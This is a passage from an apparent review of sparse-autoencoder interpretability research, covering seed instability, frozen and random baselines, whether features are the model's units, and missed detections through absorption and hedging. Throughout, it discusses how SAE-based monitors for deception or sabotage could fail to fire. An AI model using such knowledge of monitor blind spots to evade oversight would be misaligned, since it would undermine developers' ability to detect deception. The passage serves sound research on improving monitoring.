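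To see how much each group mattered, the researchers removed randomly chosen stable or unstable features from the SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. They removed four unstable features for every stable one. Unstable features fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and rarely fired as strongly. Removing equal numbers would therefore have removed much less activity from the unstable group, which alone could have explained a smaller effect. The four-to-one ratio roughly evens out the total activity, though it overcompensates if we count only how often features fire, since 4 × 0.18 is 0.72, which is more than 0.44.

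Removing stable features still damaged both the predictions and the reconstruction far more than removing unstable ones. This is good evidence that the unstable features contribute little to GPT-2's handling of ordinary text. It is weaker evidence about safety, because removing a feature that matters in one conversation out of 10,000 would barely change an average over ordinary text.

The most important features are also an exception. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranked the features of a GPT-2 SAE by importance and found that 47 of the top 50 did not recur. Activations vary enormously along one direction, and different runs cover that direction with different sets of features. When the researchers removed that direction before training SAEs on several models, 73 to 99.5 per cent of the top 50 recurred. This need not conflict with the earlier removal experiment,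 since a random draw from 16,384 features will seldom include many of the top 50. But researchers would naturally start with the most important features, which could be the ones that depend most on the seed.

### The same space, divided differently

When a feature from one training run doesn't appear in another, the new SAE may have missed something, or it may have divided the same part of activation space differently. A three-dimensional example can show how the latter happens.

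Suppose one run learns features along the three axes, (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), while another learns these directions:

a = (2,2,−1)/3, b = (2,−1,2)/3, c = (−1,2,2)/3

The vectors a, b and c each have length 1, because (4 + 4 + 1)/9 = 1. They are at right angles to one another; for example, a · b = (4 − 2 − 2)/9 = 0. So they span the same three-dimensional space as the axes. The cosine between one of them and an axis is the vector's entry for that axis, either 2/3 or −1/3. No cosine exceeds 0.67, so at a threshold of 0.7 every feature in both runs counts as unmatched.

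The axis features and the tilted features may have the same training loss. The axis features rebuild the activation (5,5,2) with strengths 5, 5 and 2, and the tilted features rebuild it with strengths 6, 3 and 3. Both reconstructions are exact, both use three features, and both sets of strengths add up to 12, so the reconstruction and sparsity terms of the loss are the same.

By contrast, a single axis feature can represent the activation (5,0,0). The tilted features would need strengths of 10/3, 10/3 and −5/3, and an SAE does not allow negative strengths. If the training data include many activations like this one, the SAE will learn the axis features. The choice is ambiguous only when the underlying features usually occur together, so sparse data tend to remove the ambiguity.

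Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues took the unstable features of one run and found the main directions that they jointly span. These directions accounted for the unstable features of other runs almost as well as for those of the original run, so the subspace recurred even though the individual features did not.

Gerasimov and colleagues then built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which they confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. Features in the plane had only about a 25 per cent chance of recurring, although the runs found roughly the same plane. This shows that confining features to a plane can make them unstable, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it does not prove that all unstable features in real models arise this way. The shared subspace in GPT-2 also has far more dimensions than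 a plane. By their measure of effective dimension, it takes up about 60 per cent of the whole space, so knowing that it recurs would not help much in locating a particular concept.

### Sparsity, training data and prediction

If ambiguity causes instability, allowing more features per token should increase instability, because the SAE then has more ways to rebuild the same activation. The GPT-2 results fit this prediction. In the table, explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE captures.

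| SAE type | Features active per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |

ReLU SAEs are much more consistent across training runs than TopK SAEs at a similar sparsity, but they reconstruct activations less accurately. Developers who choose an SAE for its low reconstruction error may therefore get a less reproducible set of features.

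Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much steeper drop. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. About 64 per cent of features were stable when the SAE kept 64 features per token and 56 per cent when it kept 128, but only 3.4 per cent when it kept 256. In that last case, 69 per cent of the features never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16 per cent were stable. Setting a separate matching threshold for each dictionary did not close the gap. Activations in this model have 512 entries, so an SAE that keeps 256 features per token is hardly sparse, which may be why so few features recur.

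Training on more data makes SAE features more consistent. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE, the share of features with a strict match rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 29 per cent at 50 million. Reconstruction came close to that of the large run well before the features did, so a low reconstruction error does not show that the features have stabilised. Even far more data does not seem to solve the problem, since the share of unstable features levelled off at around 8 per cent when Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens.

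Retraining a large SAE several times takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to predict stability from a single run. Lim and colleagues did this with a classifier that uses six simple statistics, such as how often a feature fires and how much worse the reconstruction is without it. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for firing frequency alone. A classifier trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it did worse than chance, but reached 77 per cent after the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model.

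The best single predictor of stability was crowding, a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded features were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite because a crowded region seems to allow more ways to divide it up. Crowded regions might also produce more accidental matches, so the researchers compared when matched features fired. The strengths of matched features had a typical correlation of 0.90, against almost none for the second-best match, so the matches look real, at least for features that recur. Ambiguity about how to divide a region could still be why other features fail to recur, but it does not seem to depend on crowding alone.

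### The case for consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field should make consistency between runs a priority and report it routinely. Without consistency, other researchers cannot easily replicate a finding about a feature, and every retrained SAE needs labelling from scratch. They argue that even if features are merely a useful way of dividing up activations, the division is more useful if its parts are stable. In response to fears that strict standards would stifle exploration, they concede that features from a single run are fine for exploring, but they want measured stability for stronger claims, including safety verification. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, also recommends reporting stability alongside reconstruction error.

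Song and colleagues are more optimistic than Paulo and Belrose about how consistent features can be across training runs. They match the features of two dictionaries one to one and average the cosine similarity over all pairs. TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored 0.80, but this is not the share of features that recur. About one pair in six had a cosine below 0.58, and a language model judged the labels in such pairs to have little in common. The researchers had also picked the training settings that gave the highest score. In their tests, TopK SAEs were more consistent than ReLU SAEs, whereas Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. One likely reason is that the ReLU SAE Song and colleagues trained had many features that seldom fired, which lowered its average.

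Their artificial data also show that two runs can disagree without either being wrong. With 160 SAE features and only 80 true ones in the data, each run recovered the true features well, with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs scored only 0.77 against each other. Several learned features could represent the same true one, and how they did so differed between runs.

### Remedies and what they cost

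In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested one simple remedy, penalising large weights during training, on TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among features that remained in use, the share that recurred across three seeds under a strict test rose from under 2 to about 35 per cent. The share of trials in which steering worked also rose, from 6.3 to 13.0 per cent.

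But the penalty also killed about 90 per cent of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the SAEs used for steering. The number of recurring features therefore rose much less than the percentage, from roughly 330 (2 per cent of 16,384) to roughly 600 (35 per cent of 1,699). Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary would bring most of the same benefit, but they did not test this.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that had recurred most often, and briefly trained a new SAE from them. Compared with an ordinary SAE, the new one had far fewer unstable features and captured almost as much of the activation. Its labels scored slightly better, but it did slightly worse on two tests that involve removing features.

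*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) restricts the directions that an SAE can learn. Each must be close to a weighted average of real activations, which the researchers first summarise as 32,000 cluster centres. On the image model DINOv2, this raised the average cosine similarity between runs from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Some of this agreement may come from initialisation, because their code starts each direction at one of the centres, so runs that share the centres also share a starting point. Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text but could not get competitive reconstruction.

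An ensemble combines the features of several SAEs. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, combined eight SAEs, either by training them from different seeds or by training each new one on the reconstruction error left by the earlier ones. On Gemma 2 2B, features had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with their best match in other ensembles under the first method and 0.58 under the second. For a single SAE with as many features as the whole ensemble, the average was 0.27. The measure is lenient because it accepts the best match from any of four other ensembles.

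Ensembles of SAEs trained from different seeds also contain many near-copies of the same feature. When Gadgil and colleagues tried to remove information about gender from a classifier by ablating 20 features, such ensembles did worse than a single large SAE, probably because copies of the ablated features remained. A developer who tried to suppress a "deception" feature in an ensemble could run into the same problem.

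### Features for rare and dangerous things

The concepts that matter most for safety may be rare in the text used to train an SAE, and rare features are less likely to reappear in another training run. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, the 127 rarest features, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their matches in another run, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most frequent features. Templeton and colleagues considered a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, which would be far rarer than any of these. Song and colleagues list rare but potentially critical features as a problem for future work.

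But frequency only partly explains which features recur across runs. Paulo and Belrose found many orphans that fired more often than features shared by all nine runs. A feature for deception also has more in common with the stable features of GPT-2, which tend to reflect meaning and grammar, than with the unstable ones about spelling. Safety features may therefore be either more or less stable than average.

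Directly measuring the stability of features with safety labels would settle this, but none of these studies reports it separately. The classifier of Lim and colleagues cannot substitute for that measurement when the features are rare. It excludes features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or less than about once in 13,000, because its statistics are unreliable for them.

Retraining only partly protects against missing such a feature. If each run independently has a probability p of learning it, n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.5, five runs all miss it about 3 per cent of the time. With p = 0.05, the upper limit for an unstable feature in GPT-2, five runs all miss it 77 per cent of the time, and a developer would need 59 runs to bring that below 5 per cent. A developer who searched a handful of dictionaries and found no feature for hidden sabotage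 would then have learned very little.

This calculation may be too pessimistic if a run that lacks the feature still represents the same concept across several other features. A monitor that reads those features together might detect the concept. Gerasimov and colleagues show that the subspace recurs across runs, but they did not test whether anyone could build a detector from it.

A developer could also test whether an audit's conclusion, rather than each feature, holds up when the SAE is retrained. After an audit like that of Sonnet 4.5, researchers could train a second SAE with a different seed, rank its features in the same way, and give the list to colleagues who had not seen the first one. If those colleagues also suspected evaluation awareness, the suspicion would not depend on the seed, even if the second SAE had no feature matching "fake or suspicious content".

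## Are the features the model's own units?

Even a feature that appears in every training run may not be a unit that the language model computes with. Nobody has a list of a real model's units to check features against, so researchers have relied on indirect evidence: SAEs reconstruct activations well, their features have sensible labels, and some features track known concepts. This evidence is weak if an SAE could do just as well on these measures without finding the model's units.

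### Artificial data with a known answer

Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. The SAEs were given the same number of features, 3,200, and also used about 20 per activation. Developers don't know how many directions a real model has or how many it uses at once, so these SAEs had an unusually good chance of finding the true directions.

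In the simpler version, where every direction was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions. BatchTopK SAEs, JumpReLU SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs (which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones) explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. Only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a BatchTopK feature with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

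In the more realistic version, the rarest directions appeared in about 3 activations per million and the most common in about 6 per cent. All four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, so that measure could not be used to tell which SAE had recovered the most directions. TopK recovered 43 per cent of them, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all among the most common.

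Real activations may be less crowded than the artificial ones, which combined 20 directions in 100 dimensions, or one for every five. An SAE that the same researchers trained on a real model used 160 features in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14. Crowding makes directions harder to separate, so the exact recovery rates may not carry over. But TopK scored almost perfectly in the simpler version, so the task was possible, at least when no direction was rare. The artificial directions also occurred independently, unlike concepts in text. On SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated directions, TopK again did best, and the other three again reconstructed activations well but recovered the directions poorly.

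### SAEs with random parts

Real models offer no answer to check against, so Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE scores when they prevent it from learning properly. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts fixed at random values:

- In a frozen decoder SAE, the feature directions are random and never change. Training adjusts only the encoder, so the SAE learns when each feature should fire.
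- In a soft-frozen decoder SAE, the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- In a frozen encoder SAE, the weights that determine what each feature responds to are random. Training adjusts the firing thresholds and the directions.

The researchers got the idea for the soft-frozen version by watching ordinary training. After 5 per cent of the training steps, most of a JumpReLU SAE's directions had barely moved, but it already explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end.

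They then ran the usual tests. To test label quality, they had a language model predict from each feature's label which passages made the feature fire. For probing, they picked the feature that best separated texts with and without a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and measured how accurately it classified new texts, where guessing gives 0.50. For editing, they transferred feature strengths from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. The editing score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

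The best frozen version scored close to the fully trained SAE on each test: 0.87 against 0.90 for label quality, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. However, no single frozen version was best on all three tests. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
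|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No frozen version matches the trained SAE on all three measures. In 30 comparisons covering two SAE types and three model layers, trained SAEs did significantly better on explained variance every time, on probing 21 times and on editing 20 times.

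The near-tie on label quality is also less surprising than it looks, because label scores depend on when a feature fires, and the soft-frozen SAE learned its firing rules as usual. The frozen encoder tests random firing rules directly, and only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7. Learning therefore improves the labels, although it is odd that so many random rules produce a describable feature.

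The soft-frozen directions are less random than their name suggests, too. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any random starting point. They conclude that the SAE cannot be representing the model's true directions. But a feature can move part of the way. If r is its random starting direction and t is a true direction at right angles to it, the feature can learn

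d = 0.8r + 0.6t

This vector has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with r, so the constraint allows it. Its cosine similarity with t is 0.6, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions average about 0.02, so the SAE could still learn a lot about the true directions. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity with r from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity with t to about 0.31, probing scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing scores from 0.73 to 0.68. Scoring well on these tests seems to require learning very little about the true directions.

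Some of the tests may not be sensitive enough to separate good SAEs from bad ones. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it leaves all the other facts unchanged. One frozen SAE for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, yet it scored 0.49 on editing, against 0.53 for the trained SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, and found that two of its measures should not be used. The others were noisier and worse at distinguishing between SAEs than the field had assumed.

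Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That seems right. A label score of 0.90 is weak evidence that a feature is one of the model's units if an SAE with nearly fixed directions scores 0.87, but this doesn't show that the trained features are arbitrary. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE also train the three frozen versions and report the gap on each test.

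### SAEs trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The copies had learned nothing, yet in many settings their features had label scores similar to those from the trained models. The similarity was greatest for the larger models.

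As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the same word had a different input vector every time. Label scores then fell to near chance. This fits one explanation they consider, that text already has a sparse structure and a random network largely preserves it. If the word "serendipitous" always enters the network as the same vector, an SAE can learn a feature for that word even if the network does nothing useful with it.

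In trained models, features fired on a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In random models, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Label scores did not reflect this difference because a feature for a single word is easy to describe. The paper was originally titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but its new title identifies the scores as the problem.

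Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others thought the result was valid but partly explained by the labelling method, according to a commenter's summary of their replies in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. The commenter was not very surprised by the result because they believed that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

A feature labelled "deception" may only respond to words such as "lie" or "trick". A model with random weights probably has no feature for deception as an abstract idea, but it could well have one that fires on those words, and a labelling model might describe both kinds of feature the same way. Developers could check for this by training an SAE on a randomised copy of their model and seeing whether a feature with the same label appears.

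### Features that split and merge

An early study, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), described a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded text. If the model had a fixed set of units, we might instead expect the larger dictionary to keep the smaller one's features and add some that were missing.

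Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing SAEs with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, mainly for GPT-2. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not break down into smaller parts).

Researchers tested completeness by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and the added feature duplicated it. In an SAE with 1,536 features, 657 of them, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, and the same was true at each larger size they tried.

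Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It approximated each of 49,152 directions using about four parts from a set of 2,304. The parts of a feature for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of smaller SAEs. But they explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, so the Einstein feature may contain something they leave out.

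The sparsity term in the loss encourages such merging, just as it favoured the slanted direction over horizontal plus vertical. If "German" and "scientist" often occur together, activating one merged feature incurs a smaller penalty than activating two separate ones, and a larger dictionary has room for more such combinations. Training a larger SAE could therefore capture features that a smaller one misses, but also merge more of the model's own units.

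### The theory of atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* argues the opposite, that large SAEs do approach a fixed set of units. It assumes that a model builds each activation from at most K directions, called atoms, drawn from a fixed set. Its first theorem shows that if the activations include a rich enough range of combinations of atoms, the atoms are the only efficient description. Any smaller dictionary that reconstructs the activations exactly must use at least 2K directions for some of them.

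A second theorem covers SAEs that are too small to hold every atom. If an SAE has m features and reconstructs nearly as well as possible for its size, it recovers atom i whenever

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of texts in which the atom is present, T(m) is the sum of those shares for all atoms except the m most common, and C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the SAE recovers rarer atoms. The paper gives the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word when describing the two together, but describing a tree on its own then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for the tree and the sidewalk work better overall.

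The theory makes three predictions, which the researchers tested with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features:

- Small SAEs should share many features with all larger ones. About 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE.
- SAEs trained on different texts should share features that are common in both. Between 26 and 59 per cent matched, even when one SAE saw only datasets built from Wikipedia and the other saw none of them. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was at most 15 per cent and usually near zero.
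- Broad features that split as dictionaries grow should eventually return. With 512 features, one feature fired on nearly all words starting with "ab", "ap" or "as". With 2,048, the closest feature caught only 24 to 39 per cent of them, because narrower features had taken over. With 131,072, a broad feature again caught more than 90 per cent, alongside the narrower ones.

The last result suggests a different interpretation of the "Einstein" feature. On this theory, SAEs merge atoms when they have too few features in the dictionary or can use too few at a time. The broad "a" feature no longer disappeared temporarily when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use more features per text. Leask and colleagues' SAEs used about 43 features per token at nearly every size, so their largest dictionaries may have been too sparse to separate the atoms. But to apply this advice, a developer needs to know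 K, which nobody knows for a real model.

The evidence comes from two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for search and comparison and do not write replies. The researchers suggest studying the activations inside ordinary language models as a natural next step. Shared features could also reflect the structure of language itself, which Heap and colleagues showed can survive even in a random network.

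The theorem also guarantees little about rare atoms. If atoms become rarer according to a power law with exponent 1.5, the number guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the cube root of the dictionary size. For 131,072 features, that is about 51, up to a constant factor. Simulations recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees. Still, in both the theory and the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs find common features before rare ones.

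### The case for neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, questioned whether researchers need SAEs at all. Researchers had turned to SAEs because neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7 per cent of neurons. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that these failures came from poor tools and flawed models, and that the field misread the evidence for superposition.

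These neurons are in the part of each layer called the MLP. Each responds to the incoming activation and adds one fixed direction to it, scaled by how strongly the neuron fired. They are the model's own units in the sense that the model computes every one of them. Researchers do not have to train anything to find them, and no random seed affects which ones they find.

Part of Cammarata's evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model from early interpretability work. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had made sense. Cammarata retrained the model with modern improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. The same model was the source of a well-known example of superposition, in which a car detector appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who found that circuit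 with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron recovers the car from the combination, and that the network was therefore not storing it there.

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron can fire positively or negatively, and the audits count each sign separately. About 90 per cent of these signed neurons had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Many functions that seemed unrelated made sense once Cammarata looked at how the neuron had developed during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and eventually fired on "do it yourself".

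Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on how many weak firings the auditor includes and on what the auditor treats as one job. The same choices make SAE labels hard to score. But the essay has already prompted more formal work. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, calls neurons sparse, easy to describe and predictable.

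*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questions the claim about sparsity because the companion paper's figures come from a single model. In that model, keeping the strongest 7.8 per cent of neurons in the parts tested raised the prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. In 23 other open models, the share needed to stay within the same limit was often much larger. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold. An explanation that involves a fifth of a large model's neurons is not much use to an auditor, even if each neuron is clear.

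Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the activation as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, so it looks polysemantic only if we consider just what makes it fire. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

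Even if neurons are this clear, superposition could still occur, just as a neuron can respond to several things without superposition (*Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* gives three ways). Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 460,000 neurons, each with its own direction, but the activations between its layers have only about 4,000 entries, so many of those directions must overlap. Researchers train many SAEs on activations between layers, and to read those activations they would still have to separate the overlapping directions.

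### Does a safety decision need the true units?

A feature used as an alarm for deception has to fire on deception and rarely on anything else. A merged or split feature may do that well, even if it isn't one of the model's own units. If a dictionary divides deception among several features, a developer can monitor them all. Leask and colleagues similarly suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

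One of the model's own units might even make a worse detector. The "John" neuron has one clear function, but a developer who used it to detect hacking would also get alerts for text about Bible study. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons are usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, but steer behaviour about as well as trained methods.

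Whether a feature matches one of the model's own units matters more when a developer relies on it in new situations. Suppose an SAE has merged deception with storytelling because the two often occurred together in its training text. The feature would do well on tests built from fiction, but it could miss a model that falsifies an accounting report. If the developer knew that a feature matched a single unit for deception in the model, they would have some reason to expect it to work on both fiction and accounting reports. Otherwise, they have to test the feature on every kind of case where it needs to work, including accounting reports.

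That approach fails when nobody can supply the cases, as with a form of deception that no one has thought of. A developer can also conclude the least from seeing no deception feature fire in that situation, because SAEs recover common directions first and a feature for a rare form of deception is among the most likely to be missing from the dictionary.

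## Does a feature fire whenever its concept is present?

Even when a dictionary contains a deception feature, a model could deceive someone without that feature firing, and the feature's label does little to reveal this. Suppose a feature fires on forged invoices and fake identities but never on a model hiding its own mistakes. The label "deception" will score well on the passages where the feature fires, since they are all about deception, but that score leaves out the passages the feature missed.

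Misses matter most when a developer takes the fact that a deception feature didn't fire as evidence that the model is honest. A miss then leads the developer to a false conclusion and gives them no reason to look again.

### How often well-labelled features miss

Measuring a feature's sensitivity requires passages that contain its concept, chosen without regard to whether the feature fires on them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write such passages. For each feature, they gave the model 15 passages that made the feature fire, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also made it fire. The prompt did not include the feature's label, so a poor label could not explain why a feature failed to fire.

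In an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6 per cent) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. Most well-labelled features passed, but the label score did not predict which ones would fail. The new passages seem to have been a fair test. When people rated 62 passages that had failed to make a feature fire, they judged 79 per cent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent for passages that had made the feature fire.

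Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. These averages may be too high. Tian and colleagues left out features that fired too rarely to supply 15 passages from 2 million tokens, as well as features that stopped firing when the passages were shortened. These exclusions removed 79 per cent of the features in the largest dictionaries. The new passages also resemble ones that already made the feature fire, so the deception feature in the example above would be tested on more forged invoices and could get a perfect score.

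### Absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for misses using the first letter of a word, a concept for which the right answers are known. One feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B seemed to mean "starts with S". It detected these words with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. But it did not fire on "short", even though the model could spell the word and a probe could identify its first letter from the activation.

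A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction included a small component of the "starts with S" direction, and it fired strongly enough to supply about as much of that direction as the S feature normally would. When the researchers ablated the "short" feature, the model became much less confident about the first letter, but ablating it had no significant effect if they first removed the S component from its direction. They call this absorption because the specific feature has taken over part of the general one's function.

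An example with two-entry activations shows why training favours absorption. Suppose most words starting with S have the activation (1,0), and "short" has (1,1), where the second entry represents the meaning of "short".

| | General feature | Specific feature | Sparsity term for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | weights (1,0), direction (1,0) | weights (0,1), direction (0,1) | 1 + 1 = 2 |
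| With absorption | weights (1,−1), direction (1,0) | weights (0,1), direction (1,1) | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

With absorption, the general feature's strength on "short" is 1 − 1 = 0, and the specific feature reconstructs (1,1) by itself. Both dictionaries reconstruct every word exactly and give the same results on the other S words, so the one with absorption has the lower loss. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this for any pair of concepts in which one occurs only when the other does. Training also favors absorption in TopK SAEs, because using one feature instead of two leaves room for another.

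The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that others had released, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their absorption rate is the share of words that are absorbed, among those whose first letter a probe gets right. A word counts as absorbed if none of the letter's main features fires and one other feature clearly takes over. This rate probably underestimates the problem, since it ignores cases where several features take over together or the main feature fires only weakly. In one of their artificial examples, a general feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when the specific concept was also present, so an alarm with a threshold of 0.5 would have missed the general concept.

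Deception may have the same structure as first letters, because it is a broad concept that includes narrower ones such as phishing. If a dictionary has a phishing feature, its general deception feature might not fire on phishing emails. A developer could monitor both features, but would first have to discover the exception, and the exceptions for first letters look arbitrary. It is also unclear how common absorption is for concepts like deception. *SAEBench* (2025) changed the measure so that it works at every layer of a model, but kept the first-letter task. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts, which is closer to what a safety team would need.

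### Hedging

Using a smaller dictionary reduces absorption but worsens hedging, in which an SAE that lacks room for two correlated concepts mixes some of one into the feature for the other (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Feature Hedging*).

Suppose an SAE has a feature for concept p but none for concept c, and c is present in 20 per cent of the activations that contain p and in no others. Let p and c be directions of length 1 at right angles, and let the feature fire at strength 1 whenever p is present. If its direction is p, the average squared error on these activations is 0.2, because the SAE misses c completely one time in five. If its direction is p + 0.2c, the error falls to

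0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16

Training therefore selects the mixed direction, even though it no longer represents p alone. The encoder weights contain the same mixture, so the presence of c also affects how strongly the feature fires.

When two concepts tend not to occur together, the SAE mixes a negative amount of one into the feature for the other, which can make the feature miss its concept when both are present. If deceptive passages in the training text rarely contain code, for example, a deception feature might fire more weakly when a model uses code to deceive someone, a case an AI developer would particularly want to catch.

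Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging in real SAEs by adding 64 features to a trained dictionary, continuing training, and measuring how far the old features' directions shifted along the new ones. Hedging was worst in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but there was still some in those with 65,536. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but hedge more because their inner dictionaries are small. Adjusting how much each level counts in training improved several test scores but didn't eliminate either problem.

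### Features just below the cutoff

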